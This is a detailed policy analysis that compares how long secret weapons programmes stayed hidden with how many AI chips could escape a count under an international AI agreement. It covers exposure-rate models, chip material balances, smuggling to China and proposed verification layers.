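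If Britain is right, Russia had a nerve agent that it had never declared, and the 2017 certificate covered only what Russia had listed. But the poison in the perfume bottle could have come from an old Soviet store or from a laboratory that had recently made a few grams. Neither that poison nor the toxin that European governments say killed Navalny is evidence that Russia has enough of these agents to use in war.

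## How long hidden programmes lasted and what exposed them

In 1992, inspectors took about two months to find that North Korea's plutonium declaration was false, but Syria's undeclared bombs and rockets may have stayed hidden for 13 years. Most secret plants and production programmes fall between these extremes. The eight with reasonably clear dates took an average of 8.6 years to be exposed, measured from the start of the work to its confirmation by outsiders.

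### The cases side by side

The table includes a case if a treaty, an inspection agreement or a Security Council resolution came to ban the activity or require the state to declare it, and the state kept it secret. Outsiders must also have confirmed the activity through physical evidence, documents or the state's admission, and its start date must be known to within a year or two. For plants, the duration is counted from when work began, even if the duty to declare it came later, as at Al Hakam. For stocks, it is counted from when the state left them out of a declaration.

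This rule excludes the Soviet tanks, which went east openly, and the SS-23 missiles, which the treaty may not have covered. It also excludes South Africa's bombs, which the government dismantled before it joined the NPT, and the Novichok poison, because outsiders don't know when it was made. The average also leaves out the two entries marked with an asterisk, because each fails one condition. Russia denies that its 9M729 missile broke the INF Treaty, and nobody outside North Korea knows when enrichment at Kangson began.

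| Case | Start | First outside suspicion | Confirmed | Years | First decisive clue | Still unfound or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plants and programmes* | | | | | | |
| Soviet Biopreparat | 1974 | 1979 | 1992 | 18 | A defector | What the military institutes held |
| Iran's centrifuge work | 1985 | 2002 or earlier | 2003 | 18 | Exiles or spies named Natanz | Material from other old sites |
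| Iraq's calutrons | 1982 | Before the 1991 war | 1991 | 9 | A defector, and images of magnet parts | The centrifuge site, until 1995 |
| Iraq's Al Hakam | 1988 | 1991 | 1995 | 7 | The growth-media balance | Total output |
| Libya's centrifuge purchases | 1997 | By 2003 | 2003 | 6 | Spies in the supply network | Nothing large, as far as outsiders know |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | By 2007 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs of the interior | The fuel |
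| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006 | Before 2009 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence | Its intended purpose |
| North Korea's first Yongbyon enrichment plant | 2009 | 2002, for the programme | 2010 | 2 | North Korea showed it to visitors | Where the centrifuges came from |
| Russia's 9M729 missile* | About 2009 | Not public | Accusation in 2014 | 5 | US intelligence | Independent proof of its range |
| North Korea's Kangson plant* | Early 2000s at the earliest | By 2018 | 2024–2025 | Up to 22 | North Korean photographs | When enrichment began |
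| *Stocks* | | | | | | |
| North Korea's plutonium | 1992 | 1992 | 1992 | 0.2 | Dating of swipe samples | The amount |
| Iraq's biological bombs and warheads | 1991 | 1991 | 1995 | 4 | Iraq's admission after Kamel fled | 25 bombs |
| Libya's mustard shells | 2004 | None known | 2012 | 8 | A new government reported them | Whether the omission was deliberate |
| Syria's chemical munitions | 2013 at the earliest | 2014 | 2026 | Up to 13 | Sarin attacks in 2017 | Tonnes of agent |

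Some of these dates are debatable. Syria's reactor would count as ten years if the period ended with the IAEA's verdict in 2011, and Biopreparat as 15 if it ended when Pasechnik defected. The two 18-year cases make up just over half of the 69-year total, so the median, 6.5 years, is well below the average.

The four stocks stayed hidden for an average of 6.3 years, but the table gives almost no idea how long a stock would stay hidden under a government that kept power and did not admit to it. Libya's shells and Syria's munitions came to light only after their governments fell, and Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons four years before it admitted to them.

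### Who found them

Defectors, exiles or intelligence agencies provided the first decisive clue for six of the eight plants. Inspectors worked out Al Hakam's purpose from trade records, and North Korea revealed its own plant. Satellite images helped in several cases, but mostly after someone had given analysts a reason to look at a particular building.

Baker (2023) found a similar pattern when reviewing nuclear inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and its routine process was not the main prompt in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it began investigating mainly or only because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using special powers that the Security Council granted after the Gulf War.

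This count slightly understates the inspectors' role in North Korea. American tips led them to the waste sites, but their own samples had already shown that the country's declaration was false. As Baker notes, almost all the cases come from states without an Additional Protocol in force, so they mostly show how the older system performed. Besides secret plants, that system missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

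In about 50 years of inspections, no state is known to have diverted enough material for a bomb from a declared plant under comprehensive safeguards. No state has been caught building a secret plant to make nuclear material while it was applying an Additional Protocol, either. But Baker calls the protocol "nearly untested" against such plants, since hardly any state seeking a bomb has accepted one. The lack of known cases could mean that the protocol deters cheating, or that states inclined to cheat don't accept it.

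The main test of the treaties between Washington and Moscow is Russia's 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. In 2014, about five years after development began, the United States accused Russia of developing it in breach of the INF Treaty. By American accounts, Russia first flew the missile long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each flight could look legal unless analysts realised that both involved the same missile. Russia said the missile's range was below the treaty's limit of 500 kilometres.

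Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. Russia continued testing the missile for about two years after the accusation. Five years after the accusation, it had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of them, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union once had. Baker's judgement is reasonable if the aim was to prevent a sudden military advantage. But the early warning did not stop Russia from finishing the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

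If intelligence agencies find most secret plants, their general accuracy matters. Miller (2021) scored close to 200 American assessments, written between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. An assessment counted as correct if analysts put the chance of an event above 50 per cent and it happened, or below 50 per cent and it did not. Nearly 80 per cent were correct. Miller's online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* repeats the scoring using the political scientist Philipp Bleek's dates for each country's weapons programme, which lowers the figure to 75.3 per cent.

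Judged against Bleek's dates, analysts were right 48.9 per cent of the time in 1957 and 1958, and 82.7 per cent from 1960 to 1966. Most of the early mistakes were false positives, such as predictions that West Germany or Japan would seek a bomb. Miller checked whether better satellites, new staff or vaguer predictions could explain the improvement, and attributes it to analysts learning from these mistakes. A similar estimate from 1974 was right 89 per cent of the time.

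These scores do not measure how well the agencies found secret plants. An analyst could correctly judge that Sweden would not build a bomb without finding anything hidden. In January 1961, when the average score was already high, an American committee finished investigating why the agencies had been slow to detect Israel's weapons programme.

Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, compared American, British and German estimates of nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He wrote on the political science site Good Authority that American and British estimates were right "well over 90 percent of the time", while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, analysts had underestimated programmes' progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it, so the false alarm over Iraq in 2003 was unusual.

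Intelligence assessments tended to be more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter. Bollfrass thinks inspectors make secret work harder to hide even when they only check the accounts of declared plants. Estimates were less accurate for programmes that relied heavily on imports. Western agencies, for example, watched A. Q. Khan buy equipment for Pakistan's programme but still underestimated its progress.

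Miller argues in another study that a civil nuclear energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected, but Bollfrass found that analysts were more likely to misjudge programmes that produced nuclear energy. Both could be right, because a large civil industry attracts attention and inspectors but also gives analysts more activity to interpret.

### A yearly rate of exposure

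The simplest way to turn the table into a probability is to assume that a hidden plant faces the same risk of exposure at every moment, at a yearly rate h. To survive for t years it must survive each short interval in turn, and multiplying all those chances together gives exp(−ht). So

chance of exposure within t years = 1 − exp(−ht)

and the average time to exposure is 1 ÷ h. With an average of eight years, h is 0.125. The next table compares that example with the 8.6 years from the case table, which gives an h of about 0.116, and with what actually happened.

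| Years since the start | Average of 8 years | Average of 8.6 years | Plants actually exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 11% | 0 of 8 |
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 2 of 8 |
| 5 | 46% | 44% | 2 of 8 |
| 10 | 71% | 69% | 6 of 8 |

The formula seems to overstate the risk of exposure in the early years. It predicts that about 44 per cent of plants will be exposed within five years, but only two of the eight were, Fordow and the Yongbyon plant. That could be chance, since a true figure of 44 per cent would still produce two or fewer exposures among eight plants about one time in four. But one would also expect fewer exposures early on, because a plant under construction has fewer workers, suppliers and waste products than one that has been running for years.

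Eight cases are too few to estimate the rate of exposure precisely. If the rate is constant, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average time to exposure is about 5 to 20 years, which implies a 22 to 65 per cent chance of exposure within five years. Adding the 9M729 and the longest possible time for Kangson raises the average to 9.6 years and lowers the five-year chance to 41 per cent. These changes are small compared with the ranges above.

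### How many people can keep a secret

Another approach is to estimate exposure from the number of people who could talk. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, proposed such a model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), which he wrote to test claims such as a faked moon landing. Suppose each of N people has a small chance p of giving the secret away in a year, deliberately or by accident. The model takes the chance that at least one does so as the yearly rate of exposure:

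h = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that had come out, including the surveillance programmes Edward Snowden revealed. He chose his main value, about 4 in a million per person per year, to favour the conspirators.

Biopreparat had 30,000 to 40,000 employees. For a workforce of that size, the model gives a yearly leak rate of 12 to 15 per cent and an 82 to 90 per cent chance of a leak within the 15 years before Pasechnik defected. The secret therefore lasted longer than the model predicts, but not impossibly long. However, only employees with higher clearance knew that the work was offensive. If only one in ten knew enough to expose it, the chance of a leak in 15 years falls to between 17 and 22 per cent.

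The model's prediction for Iraq's nuclear programme also depends on who counts as an insider. The predicted probability of a leak within nine years is 61 per cent if all 27,000 scientists and workers in Davis and Kay's estimate count, but about 1 per cent if only 300 key people do. That range is too wide for the case to show whether the model is right.

Grimes's model also rests on weak evidence. He used only secrets that had become public, which should make leaks look more common than they are. Those secrets also came from a country with a free press, whereas a Soviet scientist who wanted to talk needed a way to leave the country. And the model omits means of detection that do not depend on an insider, such as seized shipments, satellite images and particles found on a wall.

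### Missing cases and different kinds of success

A more basic flaw is that the case table contains only programmes that outsiders eventually found. A proper estimate of h would divide the number of exposures by all the years that programmes spent hidden, including programmes that are still hidden, but nobody can count the years for those. If two more plants had each gone undetected for 20 years, the total would rise from 69 to 109 years while the number of exposures stayed at eight. The average would then be 13.6 years, and the chance of exposure within five years would drop from 44 to 31 per cent.

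Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear programmes remain unknown. States usually want others to know about their nuclear weapons, because an unknown weapon neither deters enemies nor brings prestige, though Israel and South Africa did not announce theirs quickly. New governments also tend to reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason hardly applies to biological or chemical weapons, which bring little prestige and which nearly every government has promised not to have. It also doesn't apply to abandoned programmes, and small ones that ended without producing a weapon are probably the most likely to remain unknown.

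The cases also differ too much to share one rate. Biopreparat operated in a closed country whose government controlled travel and the press. Foreign agencies, by contrast, had been watching Iran closely since 2002, which probably helps explain why it hid Fordow for only about three years after hiding its first centrifuge work for 18. Estimates of the risk for a new programme should therefore be based on the cases it most resembles, not on the average.

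Exposure can also mean either suspicion or confirmation. American officials suspected North Korean enrichment eight years before Hecker saw the plant, and Western governments suspected the Soviet programme 13 years before Yeltsin acknowledged it. Inspectors proved within months that North Korea had hidden plutonium, but it still went on to build nuclear weapons. Baker correctly notes that the programmes missed by the older inspections all ended or came to light before they produced a nuclear weapon. That addresses whether discovery came in time, whereas the table shows how long it took.

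The record of timely action is poor. Only the Libyan and Syrian plants were discovered before they worked and eliminated as a direct result, the Syrian one by an air raid. Biopreparat and Al Hakam had produced weapons agents before outsiders confirmed what they were. War stopped the calutrons before inspectors had identified them. Fordow was discovered before it was finished, but Iran later ran it as a declared plant. North Korea has since expanded the plant it showed to Hecker.

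### Where a 90 per cent detection rate comes from

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use a much higher detection rate than the case table would suggest. They model a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb secretly, such as AI and 3D printing, and technologies that help others find it. Each side has a score, which starts at 20 for concealment and 50 for detection. The gap is the concealment score minus the detection score, and

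chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + exp(0.4 × gap))

This formula must be the intended one, because an earlier version in the article has the opposite sign, which would make detection less likely as detectors improved. The article also assumes that states begin 0.05 secret attempts a year. If the concealment technologies initially double in capability every three years, the chance of at least one undetected attempt in a decade is 16 per cent. It rises to 23 per cent if they double every 25 months and 33 per cent if they double every seven months. Heavy early spending on detection nearly eliminates the risk in the slowest case but hardly changes it in the fastest. If states also become bolder as detection falls behind, the risk in the fastest case reaches 76 per cent without that spending.

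Allison and Herzog say they chose the factor of 0.4 to match an IAEA standard of about 90 per cent detection, from which they infer that about 10 per cent of undeclared enrichment would go unnoticed. They cite page 24 of the agency's 2001 glossary, which gives 90 per cent as the "high" value and 20 per cent as the "low" value for the chance of noticing that declared nuclear material has gone missing. Planners choose a value first, then use it to calculate how many containers inspectors should open. The 90 per cent figure is not a measured success rate, and it does not apply to plants that the state never declared. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the search for undeclared activities as a separate objective from detecting the diversion of declared material.

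The model starts with a detection chance of almost exactly 100 per cent, not 90 per cent, because the opening gap is −30. The chance falls to 90 per cent only when the detectors' lead has shrunk to about five points, which takes five and a half years in the slowest scenario. By the eighth year it is below 15 per cent. Nearly all the risk in that scenario therefore comes from the last four years, when concealment technology, growing at the assumed rate, has overtaken detection.

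The estimated rate of attempts also has problems. Allison and Herzog count four secret efforts discovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, then exclude Iraq's and North Korea's because they began before that year. That leaves two in 34 years, or 0.06 a year, close to the 0.05 they use. But Iran's centrifuge work also began before 1991, and the list omits Libya. Removing Iran and adding Libya leaves the count at two. The larger problem is that they treat discoveries as if they were all the attempts. If outsiders found only half of the attempts, the true rate would be twice as high.

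This does not invalidate the article, which presents the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. Its tests show that the results depend much more on the assumed minimum chance of detection and the states' boldness than on the factor of 0.4, which has little effect. The misreading would do more harm if someone quoted 90 per cent as the chance of finding a hidden plant, because at the average rate in the case table, a plant would have to operate for about 20 years to reach that chance of exposure.

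## How many AI chips could escape a count

As of autumn 2026, no international agreement limited or counted stocks of AI chips, so there were no declarations from which a state could have omitted them. One published estimate is that if a count began now, inspectors would fail to trace roughly a million chips, or about 5 per cent of the computing capacity sold so far. The figure is uncertain because it relies on company accounts and analysts' estimates, and nobody has counted the chips themselves.

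Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) made this estimate in *How to Catch a GPU*, which compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. How much a million hidden chips would matter depends on where an agreement sets its limits. Two of the proposals would ban chip clusters that can perform more than 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second. In 8-bit operations, those limits equal about 5,000 or 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a million would be enough for 200 or 20 clusters at the limit. Another proposal would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

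### A material balance for chips

A material balance for chips starts with everything produced, then subtracts what investigators can trace and what has broken or gone out of use. Koopmanschap and Barten took their figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They describe the totals as numbers of chips, but the unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. This matches a total of 20 million only if that total is also in H100-equivalents. The unit matters to an inspector because one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a million H100-equivalents could be as few as 400,000 chips.

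| | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|
| Sold | 20.2 |
| Assigned to a named company | 15.7 |
| Assigned to Chinese customers as a group | 1.1 |
| Other owners | 3.4 |
| Broken or retired | No estimate |

About 4.5 million H100-equivalents therefore have no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expected that further work could trace much of this, leaving on the order of a million untraced. They reached that last figure by judgement rather than calculation.

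Not knowing who owns a chip is not evidence that someone is hiding it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures, dozens of "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, may own most of the Nvidia capacity that Epoch AI cannot assign to an owner. Some of the rest belongs to projects that governments in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore have promoted. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. The Chinese group consists mainly of Huawei's chips and chips that American firms designed to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI knows roughly how many of these went to China but not which companies bought them.

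Subtracting broken and retired chips would reduce the gap further, but the figure for them is missing. The total adds up several years of sales, so it appears to include chips that have since failed or been scrapped. But it leaves out chips that manufacturers have made but not yet sold. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, about 30 per cent of its sales in a recent quarter.

The total is also out of date. In January 2026 it was just over 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten used seems to cover sales to the end of 2025. Nvidia alone shipped almost three times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI last updated its sales database on 24 November 2026, and by then the true total must have been well above 20.2 million.

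### How firmly the traced chips are traced

The 15.7 million were "traced" only in a loose sense. Nvidia does not publish a list of its customers and what each one bought, but it has said that the four or five largest account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company says it spends on buildings and equipment. This is a sensible way to estimate market shares, but it doesn't involve tracking individual chips from the factory to their owners.

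The errors can be as large as the quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten were trying to find. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Google's own chips at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range of 1.4 million for one well-known owner. In April 2026 it also found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" group. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, this had added around a million H100-equivalents of apparently ownerless capacity, as much as the whole rough bound.

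Better records would greatly narrow these ranges. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has published the size of its chip fleet for some years and its power capacity for others, so Epoch AI can estimate its holdings at the end of 2025 to within about 5 per cent. A government that joined an agreement could get an even more precise estimate by ordering manufacturers to hand over delivery records with serial numbers, like those UNSCOM had for Iraq's imported missiles.

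Production is concentrated enough to make this practical. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors could compare the memory makers' deliveries with the number of finished chips. China's own production would be harder to check, since Epoch AI has to assign all of Huawei's chips to unnamed Chinese customers. But Huawei's output is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts it at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, measured in computing capacity.

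Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as an approximate bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound holds only if the cluster consists of chips without a known owner. A state that wanted a hidden chip reserve could also ask a well-known company to leave some of its chips out of a declaration, and those chips would be among the 15.7 million.

### Owners without addresses

An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not include location, and it lists the cloud company as the owner of a rented chip even if an AI developer uses it. Customs records can narrow the search to a country. Epoch AI estimates from these records that 72 per cent of the capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

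In a separate project, Epoch AI looks for the buildings that house the chips, using news reports, building permits and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that the project had located 15 per cent of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the project now gives 45 per cent as of 6 November 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 78 per cent. According to Epoch AI, the project's list had 96 sites by late November. Open research has evidently improved quickly, but the interval implies that 22 to 70 per cent of the world's capacity may still not have been located.

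These estimates also depend partly on the ownership figures, because for most sites researchers work out the power supply from the cooling equipment, then use the ownership database to guess which chips are inside. The project concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and may miss many below 100 megawatts. Even some large buildings are hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

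Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. But chips in storage draw no power and need no cooling, so this kind of search would not find them however many there were.

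Chips can also be in storage for innocent reasons. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 CoreWeave owned about 79,000 chips that it could not yet use because it was waiting for power. An inspector who found that many chips in a warehouse would need purchase records and construction plans to tell whether they were meant for a delayed data centre or were a hidden reserve.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, has guessed a lower number, 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.05 to 2.5 per cent of the 20.2 million. The guess is for chips still unmonitored after governments had audited suppliers, searched for data centres and protected whistleblowers, so it is compatible with the figure of a million. It also allows for gaming chips that someone might collect and adapt, which the ownership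 figures do not cover. The researcher expected the number to fall as chips wore out, but knew of no good estimate of how long that would take, and said that nobody knows how many chips would escape.

### Smuggling past US export controls

The smuggling of AI chips to China is the closest thing to a real test of how many chips could escape a count. Smugglers have to get chips out of legal trade without the manufacturer or the US government noticing. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 extended them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

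CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range of the low tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI assumes that the largest companies' purchases did not include these chips, so most of them are probably in the "other owners" row above, where 660,000 would be about a fifth of the total.

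Even the median is higher than the top of the range guessed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But chips smuggled past American controls would not have to stay hidden under a new agreement, because selling them is legal in China and a Chinese government that joined could declare them.

The next table shows how some of the cases came to light. The figures are from Epoch AI, except those on the universities, which are from C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit trade. Many of the allegations remain unproven.

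| Case | Chips | What made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker | About 80,000 | A US indictment in 2026 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | Journalists compared its imports with a count by Nvidia |
| Aperia and Li Ming | About 15,600 | Apparently the arrests in Singapore |
| Three brokers | About 9,200 | Reports by journalists |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | A prosecution that ended in a plea deal |
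| Chinese universities and institutes | At least 56 | Chinese government procurement records |

The Supermicro case is the largest. US prosecutors say the employees sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, all from April and May 2025, although other passages suggest that at least half of the total went there. The Commerce Department had blocked shipments to the front company long before the case became public.

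Megaspeed came under suspicion because of a material balance. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. C4ADS also found that the people who ultimately control the company may have ties to China, which adds to the suspicion. Still, the missing 50,000 are fewer than the chips CoreWeave was probably storing for ordinary reasons, and under Epoch AI's model it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

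Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. This matches the combined value of the Aperia and Li Ming entries, so the table lists them together. The brokers came closest to being informants. One, who called himself William, arranged an order of 2,400 H100s, so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. Epoch AI counts the deal as smuggling and excludes attempts known to have failed, so the inspection apparently did not prevent the smuggling.

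Trade records also point to smuggling that nobody has connected to a particular company. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though differences in how customs offices classify the same goods could also contribute to it. C4ADS traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but they were worth only $13.4 million in total. Private messages can also provide evidence of smuggling, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

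Paper records and journalists have been much more useful against chip smuggling than they were against secret weapons plants, partly because smugglers have to buy from foreign companies, cross borders and find customers. In 2024 reporters found dozens of Chinese dealers openly offering banned chips. A state that hid chips already on its territory from a count would not need to advertise them or take them through customs, so it would leave fewer records of this kind.

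### Why the cases give no detection rate

Court cases and news reports give a rough number of detected chips, but nobody knows the total, just as nobody knows how many secret weapons plants remain hidden. Epoch AI therefore works in the other direction:

total smuggled = smuggled chips detected ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of about 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent. It bases this partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and about 33 per cent of corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China, the total reaching China would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Dividing the known cases by Epoch AI's total would therefore mostly give back the detection rate Epoch AI assumed.

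The known cases are also an uneven sample. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, so a single acquittal or new indictment could change the total substantially. Cases from 2025 may still be secret because investigations take time. When the authorities catch a regular smuggler, they often learn about earlier shipments too, which raises the share of smuggling that eventually comes to light, though only after the chips have gone.

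Epoch AI's second estimate does not depend on the assumed detection rate. It multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Over both years the total is around 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. If 150,000 is again the number detected, the detection rate is 21 per cent at the central estimate, with a range of 7 to 65 per cent.

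## What success rate a hidden chip reserve might have

Nobody has measured how often a hidden reserve of AI chips would succeed, so any figure rests on assumptions. If the yearly exposure rate were slightly below that of past secret weapons plants, a reserve would have about a 61 per cent chance of staying hidden for five years. Other defensible rates give chances from 22 to 86 per cent.

### What counts as success

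A state that hides chips can succeed in three ways. Others may fail to find the reserve within a set time, such as five years. They may fail to find it before the state uses it, for example to train a model that the agreement forbids. Or they may find it but fail to respond effectively.

A fixed time limit simplifies the calculation but can mislead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which a follower secretly continues its research while the leader stands still. The others have to detect the cheating and respond before the follower catches up. In the model's calibration, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts after a year of compliance and 5.74 months after two. The time shrinks because computing capacity keeps growing during the pause. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would therefore be in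 time if it started at the beginning, but about six weeks late if it started a year into the pause, not counting the time needed to respond. An agreement that also stopped chip production should slow this decline.

Discovery may also have no consequences. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), which draws on an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, remarks that states tend not to invoke challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power. The remark comes from the paper's recommendations, not its statistical findings, but it fits the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also describes that treaty's challenge inspections as never used. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips, would not need such backing, because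 each has a veto in the Security Council.

The Uppsala group proposes inspections that start automatically when computing data look abnormal, so that no state has to accuse another. That could work for chips in use, but not for chips in a warehouse, which would produce no such data.

### How chips compare with weapons

A state can buy chips lawfully before an agreement begins, which considerably improves its chances of keeping a hidden reserve. Iraq and Libya had to deceive suppliers or buy from smugglers, but a chip owner would only have to leave some chips off the first declaration or move them out of the area the agreement covers before the count, as the Soviet army did with its tanks.

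Smaller sites are also easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had them. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, too little to stand out. At the same ratio, 100,000 chips would need 120 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with that many would be difficult to conceal, though they do not rule it out.

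The owner could divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites, but this would give searchers 20 chances to find something. If each site independently had a 5 per cent chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 64 per cent. The owner might lose only that site, but its discovery would probably start a wider search.

Some useful research needs far fewer chips. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less capacity than eight H100s. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so overtaking the leading developers would still require a large reserve.

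The civilian uses of AI chips help a state that wants to hide them, but perhaps less than it first appears. The Uppsala group calls dual use "structurally harder" for AI than for chemical weapons, because sarin has no civilian purpose while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Baker adds that AI has no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling. Inspectors cannot swab a chip to learn what it computed. But if an agreement required states to declare every AI chip, any undeclared store would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to know its purpose.

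The hider's biggest advantage is probably that a stored chip reserve, unlike a weapons plant, needs no continuing supplies and hardly any staff. That advantage ends when the state switches the chips on, because the site then needs power, cooling and engineers, which raise the risk of exposure.

The number of insiders could make a secret project easier or harder to detect. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development. That is few enough for intelligence agencies to watch, and they might notice if a group of well-known researchers dropped out of sight. But Scher also expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research, so a secret project would need fewer people, leaving fewer who could expose it.

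Chip supply is concentrated, unlike uranium supply, which makes chips harder to hide. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a joint American and Chinese effort could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to the July 2026 essay *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the chip balance would be roughly 300,000. This is a forecast, and nobody has tried such a search.

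Hidden chips also lose value over time because they fail and fall behind newer models, whereas uranium enriched decades ago is still usable in a bomb. Baker suggests requiring owners to store old chips for a time before disposal, so that any they diverted would be obsolete. If an agreement stopped chip production, though, old chips would lose value much more slowly.

These differences suggest that storing chips would be less risky for a state than running a secret weapons plant. Using many of the chips would be much riskier than storing them, and possibly as risky as running the plant.

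### Optimists and sceptics

In 2023, Baker called his conclusion "qualified optimism". He thought that with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be ones that nuclear arms control had already overcome. Researchers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips do without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later, as they did with nuclear inspections.

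He also outlined a system for counting chips, with at least five layers of defence against undeclared use. One of these combines factory monitoring with inspections of declared chips, and he judged it capable of detecting at least 90 per cent of attempts to move chips to undeclared places. Random checks would do part of this work:

checks needed = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − missing ÷ declared)

If a state declared 20 million chips and 10,000 of them were missing, inspectors would need to check only about 4,600 to have a 90 per cent chance of discovering that at least one was missing.

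Baker's argument about hidden chips leaves out those that their owners bought openly before the agreement and never declared. He reasons that a chip at an undeclared location must either have come from secret production or have left a declared location, and inspectors could watch for both. The 90 per cent figure, which was already a judgement, is therefore weak evidence about a reserve that a state set aside before the first count.

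Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six "largely independent" layers of verification:

- security features built into chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

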